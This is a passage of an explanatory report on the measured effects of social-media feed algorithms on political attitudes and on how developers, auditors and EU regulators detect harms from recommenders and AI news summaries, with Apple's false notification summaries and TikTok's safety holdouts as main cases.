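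The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had. About 85 per cent said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
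|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considered investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved users' policy priorities by 4.7 points towards issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also raised the share of users who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and lowered the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president by 7.4 points. Switching it off had no measurable effect on any of these. Neither change affected party allegiance or affective polarisation.

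The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are imprecise because they come from only the 1,206 people who began with a chronological feed. The true change in priorities could plausibly be as small as 0.7 points or as large as 8.7. The evidence is stronger for an index combining all the political questions, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. Among people who switched the algorithm off, the index changed by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so a fall as large as the rise would have been easy to detect.

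The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the liberal share was almost the same in both. The ranked feed also contained more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. The algorithm gave both sides a larger share of conservative posts, rather than driving them apart by giving each more of its own views.

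### Why switching off can show nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the asymmetry. Suppose a user switches from a chronological feed to the ranked one, which includes posts by a conservative activist they have never heard of. The user likes the posts and follows the activist. If the user later returns to the chronological feed, they will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone they follow.

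The data on followed accounts support this explanation. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological feed. If both groups had viewed the chronological feed after the experiment, posts by conservative accounts would have made up 9 percentage points more of it for those who had switched. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed.

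Let *N* be a person's opinion if they never use the algorithm, *A* their opinion after using it for a while, and *R* their opinion after using it and then switching it off.

effect of switching on = *A* − *N*

effect of switching off = *R* − *A*

If the algorithm changes whom people follow, and they keep following those accounts, *R* will be close to *A*. Switching the algorithm off will then have almost no effect, however large the difference between *A* and *N*. The Facebook and Instagram experiments measured *R* − *A*, because their participants had already been using ranked feeds. A null result in these experiments therefore does not show that *A* equals *N*.

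The table fits this account. After seven weeks, new users of the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along, and so did people who had just switched it off. Only those who stayed on the chronological feed gave clearly different answers. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether also fit this account, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised.

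But the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured. For example, people who like to control what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to a ranked one.

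Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release, presents the persistence of the effects as an experimental finding. However, the researchers inferred persistence from two different groups of people and did not switch anyone's algorithm on and then off again. A stronger test would give randomly chosen newcomers a ranked feed for some weeks, switch them to a chronological one, and compare them with newcomers who had never used the algorithm.

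Experts interviewed for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the research rigorous but were cautious about applying its findings elsewhere. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said the algorithm promotes engaging posts, which in this setting were more conservative. In his view, the shift may be a by-product of competition for attention, and the same kind of ranking could favour different political views in another country. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid said the participants already used X frequently, so the study provides little evidence about new users. She added that X's algorithm changes constantly. X has since replaced the ranking system that the participants used.

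### Moving hostile posts

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, including the topics, authors and tone of the posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only the amount of hostile political content. *Science* published their experiment in 2025 under a different title.

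In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

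Participants used an unchanged feed for three days, and then the researchers ran two separate experiments for a week. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participants' politics, and exposure rose by 23 per cent. The extension did not delete any posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.

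Before and after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, while those shown more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The margins of error are also wide, and the increase in warmth could plausibly be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.06.

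Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference disappeared by the final survey. The changes had no significant effect on how often people liked or reposted content. Most participants did not notice that the extension had affected their experience, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Why the experiments disagree

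| Study | Platform | What changed | Length | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Ranked feed replaced by chronological | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube | Slanted or balanced suggestions | 23 minutes | Almost none |
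| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | More conservative on policy and news; no change in affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |

Study length alone can't explain the different results, since an effect appeared on X after one week but not on Facebook after three months. The Facebook studies are also unlikely to have been too small to detect a similar effect. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of about 0.1 standard deviations on most of their measures, roughly the size of the shift on X.

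X and Facebook differ greatly in how much political content users see. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with roughly 7 per cent of what the median user saw on Facebook. In the experiment on like-minded sources, the average participant saw about 50 fewer like-minded items a day. If 7 per cent of those were political, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day. The influence of friends, television and other websites could easily outweigh that change.

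Results also depend on which opinions a study measures. People's party loyalty and feelings about the other party tend to be stable, whereas their views on a current court case or a foreign leader can change with the news. The algorithm on X affected views on current events but not party loyalty or feelings about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but they had targeted posts likely to influence those feelings. The Facebook experiment tested the effect of agreement instead, and reducing like-minded sources lowered the uncivil share of the feed only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent.

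Together, the studies best support a narrow version of the third claim, that some changes to a feed can shift some opinions slightly within weeks. None of these experiments shows that seeing more content they agree with makes people much more extreme, and none lasted long enough to test the effect of years of use.

### Feeds that provoke

Much of the evidence about X points to a feed that is less comfortable than an echo chamber is supposed to be. The study of values in X's feed found that people often reply to posts they disagree with, and a ranking model that rewards replies will show them more of those posts.

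Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in their audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left the 806 participants feeling worse about the other party and slightly better about their own than chronological posts did. The researchers then reordered the same posts by whether users said they wanted to see more posts like them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. It contained fewer attacks on the user's own party, but about as many on the other party.

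When people choose deliberately, they may build something closer to an echo chamber than the engagement algorithm does. But the researchers had only about 20 posts per user to reorder, half of them already selected for engagement. A larger pool might have included polite posts from the other side that users would have welcomed.

This also makes it risky to treat opposing views as a cure. Piccardi and colleagues note that showing people more content from the other party reduced polarisation in one earlier field experiment and increased it in another. A thoughtful argument and an insult both count as opposing content, but they are likely to affect a reader very differently. A platform that measured only how much its users see from the other side could make their feeds look more balanced by showing each party the other's most infuriating posts.

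## How developers and auditors look for these harms

Careful developers list the possible harms before they decide what to measure, because they can easily miss a harm by measuring the wrong thing.

### A hazard table

For each way a product can fail, a hazard table records who would be hurt, how likely the failure is and how easily anyone would notice it. A product team fills it in before building a feature and updates it as evidence comes in. This is one row for a phone feature that condenses news alerts:

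| What can fail | Who is hurt | How likely | How visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary merges two stories or drops a qualifier, and makes a false claim about a named person | The person named, readers who believe it, and the news outlet whose logo appears beside it | Rare for any one alert but almost certain across millions, and more likely when several alerts share one line | Low, because the line looks plausible and few readers open the article |

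According to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Notifications Summaries Were So Bad It’s Just Turning Them Off* (2025), one of Apple's summaries of BBC alerts falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of shooting the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself.

Teams can easily underestimate how likely a harm is if they think about one alert at a time. If a phone maker summarises 10 million news alerts a day, and one summary in 10,000 makes a false claim about somebody, its users are sent 1,000 false claims a day.

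The harder an error is to notice, the less a team can rely on complaints to find it. Users report an app that crashes, but they may not notice a believable false alert, so the team has to look for such errors itself. Gizmodo pointed out that some readers would not know that the mistake was Apple's and might blame the BBC.

### Tests before release

To test for unequal treatment, developers change one detail in a text, such as a name or an ethnicity, and compare the outputs. Rickman did this with care records and AI Forensics with fictitious news stories, as described earlier. Language models can summarise the same text differently each time, so testers also need to run the unchanged text repeatedly. If a model mentions a suspect's age in 60 per cent of summaries in one batch and 63 per cent in an identical batch, a three-point gap between men and women is little evidence of unequal treatment.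 Testers can check a ranking model that reads posts in the same way, by rewriting a post in another dialect and seeing whether its score changes.

Developers test for input-order bias by shuffling the sources. Ma tried all six possible orders of three articles. Ten articles have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but testers can put every article in every position once using only ten, by moving the first article to the end each time. They then check how much of each article the summary keeps at each position. Shuffling is less suitable for notifications, because their order carries information. If one alert corrects an earlier one, the summary should follow the correction.

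An average error rate can hide a higher rate on the inputs that matter most. Suppose a model summarises 900 single alerts and gets 9 wrong, then summarises 100 bundles of alerts about different stories and gets 20 wrong. Its overall error rate is 2.9 per cent, but its rate for bundles is 20 per cent. Developers therefore need to report errors separately, and set separate limits on them, for very short inputs, ambiguous inputs and high-stakes subjects such as deaths, arrests, elections and medicines.

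Each group also has to be large enough. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the chance that a test of 100 inputs finds no errors at all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error takes about 300 inputs. For an error that occurs once in 10,000 alerts, it takes about 30,000.

Testing a recommender once cannot reveal a feedback loop, so developers can simulate several rounds of retraining:

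1. Train the ranking model on a real log.
2. Let simulated users react to what it recommends.
3. Add their reactions to the log and retrain the model.
4. Repeat, recording after each round how varied each user's feed is and how evenly the system spreads exposure.

The results depend heavily on how the simulated users behave, so developers should test several kinds of user, including some who get bored and some who search for things themselves. They should also add a comparison run with randomly chosen items. If the feed narrows to a few topics with every kind of user, the design probably needs to change. If it narrows only when users never get bored, the team should measure after release whether real users do.

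### When a language model marks the test

Checking 30,000 summaries by hand is impractical, so developers often have a language model judge them. Earlier sections gave error rates for judges that check individual claims. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) measured an additional problem with judges that compare two whole summaries and pick the better one.

Researchers took 562 news and how-to articles with human-written summaries of about 100 words and had several models write summaries of the same length. Nine judge models, mostly with 1 to 12 billion parameters, then chose between a human and a machine summary of each article. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers recorded a preference if the judge chose the same summary both times, and a tie if its choice changed with the order.

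The model judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest favoured the machine summary more strongly when it shared less wording with the human one, even when it came from a model with only 1 billion parameters. When the two summaries were similar, the judges more often chose by position, with larger models tending to pick the second summary and smaller ones the first.

Fang and colleagues did not ask people which summaries were better, so some of the machine summaries may really have been better. They also tested only small models as judges, and larger ones may do better. But the pattern is worrying because people clearly preferred human summaries in the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, described earlier. A company that compared its summariser with its editors in this way could conclude that the software wrote better summaries when the judge only favoured its style.

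When a language model judges pairs of summaries, showing it each pair in both orders exposes position bias but not a preference for machine-written text. Asking narrow questions, such as whether the source supports a particular claim, makes style less likely to influence the verdict. People should also recheck a random sample of the model's verdicts, including summaries it passed, because rechecking only those it rejected would never reveal the errors it missed.

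### Why a short trial can approve a harmful change

After these tests, companies usually try a change on some real users. In an A/B trial, the software randomly assigns people to the old or the new version, so any difference between large groups is probably due to the change. What the company learns depends on what it measures and for how long.

Suppose a new ranking model immediately raises the time people spend in an app by 3 per cent, but also annoys some of them, so that an extra 0.2 per cent of users leave each week. Compared with the old version, total time after a number of weeks is

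1.03 × 0.998^weeks

After two weeks the new model is ahead by 2.6 per cent, and the company releases it. After a year it would be behind by about 7 per cent.

The harm in that example eventually reduces engagement, but other harms increase it. Angry replies count as engagement, and so does a teenager's scrolling at two in the morning. Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If a change leads 1 per cent of users to watch for two more hours a night, average use rises by only 1.2 minutes, which looks like a modest success. To notice the problem, the company would have to look at its heaviest users separately, or measure something other than engagement, such as sleep or satisfaction.

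Developers who judge trials by engagement can also reject a change meant to reduce harm because it works. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the risk reports that Meta and TikTok publish in Europe with internal documents from American lawsuits. According to those documents, TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5 per cent. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app. For someone at that level, a 5 per cent cut is 12 minutes, so a tool that persuaded such teenagers to stop an hour earlier would not have met the requirement. The plaintiffs chose most of the documents released so far, and the defendants say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present their evidence.

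### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a small random group of users who keep the old version for months while everyone else gets the new one. It can reveal slow effects, such as the gradual loss of users in the example above, but not changes in what creators post.

Whether a holdout is ethical depends largely on what the company holds back. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it from flooding users with harmful content. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a confidential TikTok document obtained by Bloomberg. According to the document, the company kept 10 per cent of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to learn whether the safer feed was less "sticky".

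One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. Of these, 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break the company's rules, and almost 10 per cent did break them. His case alone cannot show what the safer feed would have changed for him. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) describes a court filing in which TikTok confirmed that some users keep the original version during tests but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

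The group was also far larger than a measurement of engagement requires. If the standard deviation of the time people spend in the app is about equal to the average, 150,000 people are enough to estimate that average to within about 0.5 per cent. Detecting a rare and severe harm would take many more people, but the experiment would then involve waiting for some of them to be hurt. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two US senators asked TikTok why its control groups included minors. A company can avoid much of this problem by giving everyone the protective features and using holdouts to delay those meant to increase use.

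Consent is a further problem when users have asked for protection. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a tool for resetting recommendations. New York's attorney general alleges that in 2023, thousands of people who switched on the tool got a version that did nothing, and that TikTok then compared time on the app and advertising revenue between them and users who got the real tool. According to the lawsuit, a product manager objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature about transparency and control. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

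### Complaints and incident databases

User reports are easy to collect and can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. But people report only what they notice, so reports are more useful for finding offensive posts than omissions. The people harmed also may not use the product, so a man falsely described in a news alert may never see it.

Incident databases collect failures that have become public, which helps a team add problems seen elsewhere to its hazard table. For example, the AI Incident Database groups nine reports on Apple's false news alerts under one entry. Such databases are much less useful for estimating how often something goes wrong, because they depend on press coverage and on how editors or software classify that coverage.

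*Inaccurate AI News Summaries Spark Misinformation Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, gathers articles about the BBC's first study of news assistants. An AI system classed some of the articles as reporting an "incident", in which harm has occurred, others as a "hazard", in which harm is only plausible, and others as background information. It labelled a BBC article a hazard but Yahoo's article with the same headline an incident, so anyone counting incidents by article would get a different total depending on which copy they found.

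### Audits from outside

Outsiders usually cannot run a company's trials or read its logs, so they rely on four main methods.

| Method | What it can see | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | How a system responds to a chosen history, with everything else held constant | How real people behave |
| Donated data | What volunteers watched or clicked over months or years, including in phone apps | Items they scrolled past, if the download leaves them out, and people who don't volunteer |
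| Browser extensions | What appeared on a volunteer's screen and in what order | Most use of phone apps |
| Developer interfaces | Large numbers of posts, or a model's answers to thousands of test inputs | Data the company withholds, and differences from the product that people use |

Scripted accounts are best for testing whether a particular behaviour changes a feed. Haroon and colleagues could run 100,000 of them on YouTube because they did not need volunteers. Auditors should include some accounts with identical histories, because feeds and AI answers vary even between identical users. If two identical accounts share only 70 per cent of their recommendations, and two accounts with different politics share 65 per cent, the second pair's feeds differ only slightly more than the first pair's.

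Browser extensions can record and change real people's feeds. Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds this way in an experiment on X, without the company's help. Extensions work less well for services that people use mainly through a phone app. Data that users donate can cover the app, but a viewing history may not include videos that the system offered and the user ignored. Without those, researchers cannot fully separate the user's choices from the recommender's.

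Developer interfaces are the easiest way to test a summariser on thousands of inputs, as AI Forensics did with Apple's model.

None of these methods reveals what a company has learned from its own trials, but regulators can demand internal documents. In its investigation of TikTok, the European Commission obtained such documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. An official quoted in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) said that the team had enough information without access to the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot find ways around them, but this also prevents independent researchers from checking them.

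### What EU law requires

The Commission was enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must

- assess, at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact, the "systemic risks" that their services create, including through their algorithms
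- take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks
- undergo independent audits and publish the audit and risk reports
- give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks
- offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

The last rule does not require the version without profiling to be chronological or to be the default.

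For its July 2026 report on systemic risks, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, reviewed reports from 25 services. The services include Google Search, which contains AI Overviews, and the main social networks, but no stand-alone chatbot. These duties do not apply to other services, such as software that summarises notifications on a phone.

Enforcement of the risk rules is recent. The Board records that the first decision against a company for failing to assess its risks properly came on 28 May 2026 and concerned illegal products on the shopping platform Temu. On 6 November, the European Commission objected in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that TikTok's recommender keeps showing people similar videos, even when they are about sadness, isolation or body image, and that the company had not adequately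 assessed or effectively reduced this risk. Martin reports that officials deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the harm comes from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's tools for varying the feed did not work, and that tapping "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while.

This finding is preliminary, and TikTok can contest it. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6 per cent of annual global revenue. TikTok rejected an earlier preliminary finding, on addictive design, as "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok has so far faced five preliminary findings but no far-reaching consequences, according to the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

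### What published risk reports leave out

The companies' risk reports resemble hazard tables, but often lack the detail that would make them useful. Isola (2026) examined TikTok's report for 2025 in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In the report, TikTok accepts that repeatedly watching similar videos can harm well-being even when each video is within the rules. But it gives one set of ratings, for children and adults together, to a broad category that also includes excessive use, comparing oneself with others and dangerous challenges. It rates the risk for this category as "medium-high" before its safety measures and "medium" after them.

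TikTok partly bases the lower rating on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main measure against repetition is to space out videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether it works. Removals would also have missed most of what the 16-year-old saw. Isola notes that TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows, and gives little information about how often its feed follows one such video with another.

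Other figures in the report are hard to interpret. TikTok states that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out particular words or hashtags by March 2025. That is less than 6 per cent of its EU users, because TikTok is subject to the DSA's strictest rules, which apply only to services with at least 45 million users in the EU. The figure does not show whether the filters changed what those people saw.

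Chapman and Steinberg found that the companies have much better data than they publish. Internal documents show that often fewer than 2 per cent of minors used safety features such as screen-time tools and reminders to take a break. TikTok also tracked how long different age groups spent on the app and labelled six hours or more a day "objective harmful usage". Almost none of this appears in the European risk reports.

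Reports on political risks have similar gaps. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change between the first reports and those of November 2025 in how platforms deal with risks to elections and public debate. The Board's July report lists the safety measures companies describe but doesn't identify any as good practice, so it doesn't fill these gaps.

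## Design practices that make summaries safer

Developers who find a fault in a summariser can fix it, avoid using the software on texts where it does most harm, or warn users. Apple tried all three to some extent after iPhones displayed false news under the BBC's name.

### Apple's news alerts

Apple introduced notification summaries in late 2024. When several alerts from one app pile up on the lock screen, a language model on the phone condenses them into a short text of items separated by semicolons. At first, only a small icon of an arrow and two lines showed that software had written the text.

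In December 2024, days after the feature reached the UK, a summary of three BBC alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", the false claim about a murder suspect mentioned in the previous section. Its other items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. In November, a summary of *New York Times* alerts had included "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister. It is not clear how the BBC worded its original alert about Mangione, as heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* pointed out, so outsiders can't tell whether the model misread an ambiguous headline or invented the claim.

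Two more false alerts followed on 3 January 2025. One said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, although he had not yet played the final. The other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* traced that claim to a story about a Brazilian player.

The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clearer which text was a summary. Critics thought this inadequate. Reporters Without Borders had already asked Apple to switch the feature off, and Laura Davison of Britain's National Union of Journalists, quoted by Techlicious, said the public should not have to second-guess the accuracy of news. After another error, in a summary of *Washington Post* content, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps on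 16 January (BBC News, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). It put the remaining summaries in italics and, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025), added a warning about errors to the settings.

News summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26, although the BBC had asked Apple not to bring them back. Users now choose whether to have summaries for news and entertainment, communication and social media, and all other apps. According to Miller's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, those who choose news see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." News summaries also carry the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* reports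 that the first news summary prompts the user to continue with the summaries or turn them off.

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Italics, warnings and the "Summarized by" line | None, but readers can more easily see that software wrote the text |
| Suspension for news and entertainment apps | Stopped errors in those apps for eight months |
| Choice by category | Fewer people see summaries, but each one is as likely to be wrong |
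| Improved models | Probably fewer errors, by an unknown amount |

The evidence for the last row is mostly anecdotal. A month after the release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reported that its writer could not recall any errors in iOS 26, compared with about one a week previously, and had found no reports of new controversies. In January 2026, TechRadar's *I've disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* reported that some summaries were still false, but that missing key details were a more frequent problem. Both accounts could be accurate, because missing details are harder to notice than false ones and less likely to be shared as screenshots. An AI Forensics audit published in February 2026 found invented stereotypes in the underlying model's summaries but did not test real notifications.

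Apple has since released a new generation of models. In its own tests, human graders preferred the smaller on-device model's answers on 45.6 per cent of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3 per cent. Apple also gives results for individual features, including dictation and synthetic voices, but none for notification summaries.

Apple had tested the original feature before launch. It says it graded 750 responses for each type of summary, and acknowledges that summaries occasionally removed important nuance. A test of that size is good for comparing models, but finding an error that occurs once in 10,000 alerts takes about 30,000 inputs.

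### What a good news answer contains

A developer also has to decide what counts as a good summary. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, set out a standard for news based on the errors that journalists found in the BBC/EBU study. It has four parts:

| Part | What the answer should do | An answer that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Get facts, dates, causes and quotations right | Perplexity said that Putin had been president for 25 years, counting four as prime minister |
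| Context | Include the facts and views a reader needs, and the right degree of certainty | ChatGPT left out how many extreme weather events researchers could actually assess |
| Opinion and fact | Say whose opinion it is reporting | Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact |
| Sourcing | Support key claims with suitable sources that readers can open | Gemini cited another Gemini answer on Greenland |

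Leaving out one fact can badly distort a summary, as the weather example shows. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 events analysed in 2024, or 11 per cent. According to its source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data for researchers to judge, so the share was 25 of 29, or 86 per cent. It would have been shorter and more accurate to write "Climate change intensified 25 of the 29 events with enough data."

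The toolkit divides these parts into more than 30 specific faults, which a company could turn into tests. It also covers general conduct, such as an overconfident tone. It has no guidance on how to trade one part against another when space is short. The BBC and EBU staff who wrote it have an interest in how assistants use broadcasters' work, but most of its requirements would suit anyone who reads news.

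### Giving the model a better source

Grounding means giving a model the relevant text and telling it to rely on that text instead of what it learned in training. The quality of the result depends on what the text contains. A phone summarising news alerts normally has only the alerts, which are already summaries of articles. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* calls this the basic problem and suggests the model would need access to the apps or the linked articles. But fetching articles would be technically difficult if Apple wants to keep emphasising privacy. Publishers could instead attach the article's first paragraph to each alert, so the phone would not need to fetch anything.

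Grounding a summary in specific sources makes errors easier to find, since a checker can compare the summary with those sources, but it doesn't prevent them. AI Overviews draw on retrieved pages and still make unsupported claims. When ChatGPT named Francis as pope after his death, the page it cited gave the correct name, Leo XIV.

An answer that matches its source can also be false because the source is old. Copilot accurately reported a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC when it said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. Comparing the answer with its source would not catch this error. For questions about the present, the software should therefore check the date of each source and either look for a newer one or put the date in the answer. This adds only a search and a few words.

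### Checking claims before display

The claim-by-claim method that auditors use can also run before anyone sees a summary. For the *New York Times* alerts, it would work like this:

1. The model drafts a summary with three items, including "Netanyahu arrested".
2. A checker compares each item only with the alert it came from, so that it can't accept a detail borrowed from another story.
3. It rejects the first item because a warrant is not an arrest.
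4. The model rewrites that item, and the checker tests it again.
5. If the item fails a second time, the phone shows the original alert.

How much this helps depends on the checker. Suppose that 11 per cent of draft claims are unsupported, as in AI Overviews, and that the software deletes whatever the checker rejects. The best and worst judge models in an earlier section disagreed with a human annotator on about 10 and 29 per cent of sentences. If those were their error rates on supported and unsupported claims alike, the results would be

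| Checker's error rate | Unsupported share of displayed claims | Supported claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 29% | 4.8% | 29% |

Deleting every claim the better checker flags would remove 99 of the 110 unsupported claims in a set of 1,000 draft claims, but also 89 of the 890 supported ones. Almost half the deletions would be mistakes. Some of the deleted claims might be warnings or exceptions, and the remaining text could be misleading without them. Rewriting a flagged claim or using the original text is safer.

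A model may also repeat its own mistake when it checks its work, because it still has the same outdated knowledge. But in Zyskind's experiment, systems that checked their cited papers in a separate step rejected nearly all of their own wrong claims about those papers, which is some reason for optimism. The experiment covered few claims and only one kind of error.

The check takes time and battery power. In 2024, Apple reported that its model on an iPhone 15 Pro took about 0.6 milliseconds to read each token and wrote 30 tokens a second. Reading a 200-token request and writing a 15-token verdict would take

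200 × 0.0006 + 15 ÷ 30 = 0.62 seconds

or nearly two seconds for three items. Few people would notice such a delay in a notification. In a long search answer with a dozen claims, a company could run the checks in parallel, but would have to pay for each one.

### Keeping quotations and qualifiers intact

Quoting avoids many of the errors that paraphrasing introduces. Mantia (2025), in *AI Summaries*, argues that Apple should show three shortened headlines instead of rewriting them, because a headline is already a summary and rewriting it removes context that the publisher considered necessary. But shortening a headline can also change its meaning. If the screen has room for only three words, "Mayor took bribes, rival claims" becomes "Mayor took bribes", which presents the rival's claim as fact. The software needs to cut the headline where the meaning stays intact, or let the line wrap.

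Software can check a quotation without a language model, by searching the source for the exact words. This would have caught Perplexity's version of a European Parliament statement about Turkey. The original said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity wrote that they "remain unmet". A word search can't confirm who said the words, so the software also has to match each quotation to its speaker. Quotations take up more space than paraphrases, and a text made up of them can be hard to follow.

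When a summary paraphrases, the most important words to keep are those that limit a claim, such as "not", "may", "alleged" and "according to". A developer can have the software mark these words and the claims they limit in the source, then reject any summary that repeats a claim without its limiting words. For example, the politician Alexandr Vondra praised the security that NATO membership provides in a Czech radio interview. Copilot presented his praise as fact, whereas a check for attribution would have required the summary to include "Vondra said".

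A checker has to compare a summary's meaning with its source's, as well as check for particular words such as "not". For example, surrogacy is unregulated in the Czech Republic, so the law neither forbids nor expressly permits it, but Perplexity described this as a ban. A summary can make that mistake and still keep the word "not".

Asking the model to be careful is easier but unreliable. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them overgeneralise more when summarising research. Developers should therefore test an instruction as they would any other change. Qualifiers also take up space, and if a notification has no room for a claim and its qualifiers, it is better to omit the claim than to show it without them.

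### When to show no summary

A system should abstain when its sources are too thin or contradictory to support an answer. One way to set the threshold is to compare the benefit of a good summary with the harm of a bad one. If a good summary is worth 1 and a misleading one costs 9, a summary with a probability *p* of being good is worth showing only if

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 9

which means that *p* must be above 0.9. If a misleading summary costs 99, for example because it accuses somebody of a crime, *p* must exceed 0.99. The developer has to estimate these costs, and the system's confidence has to match how often it is right.

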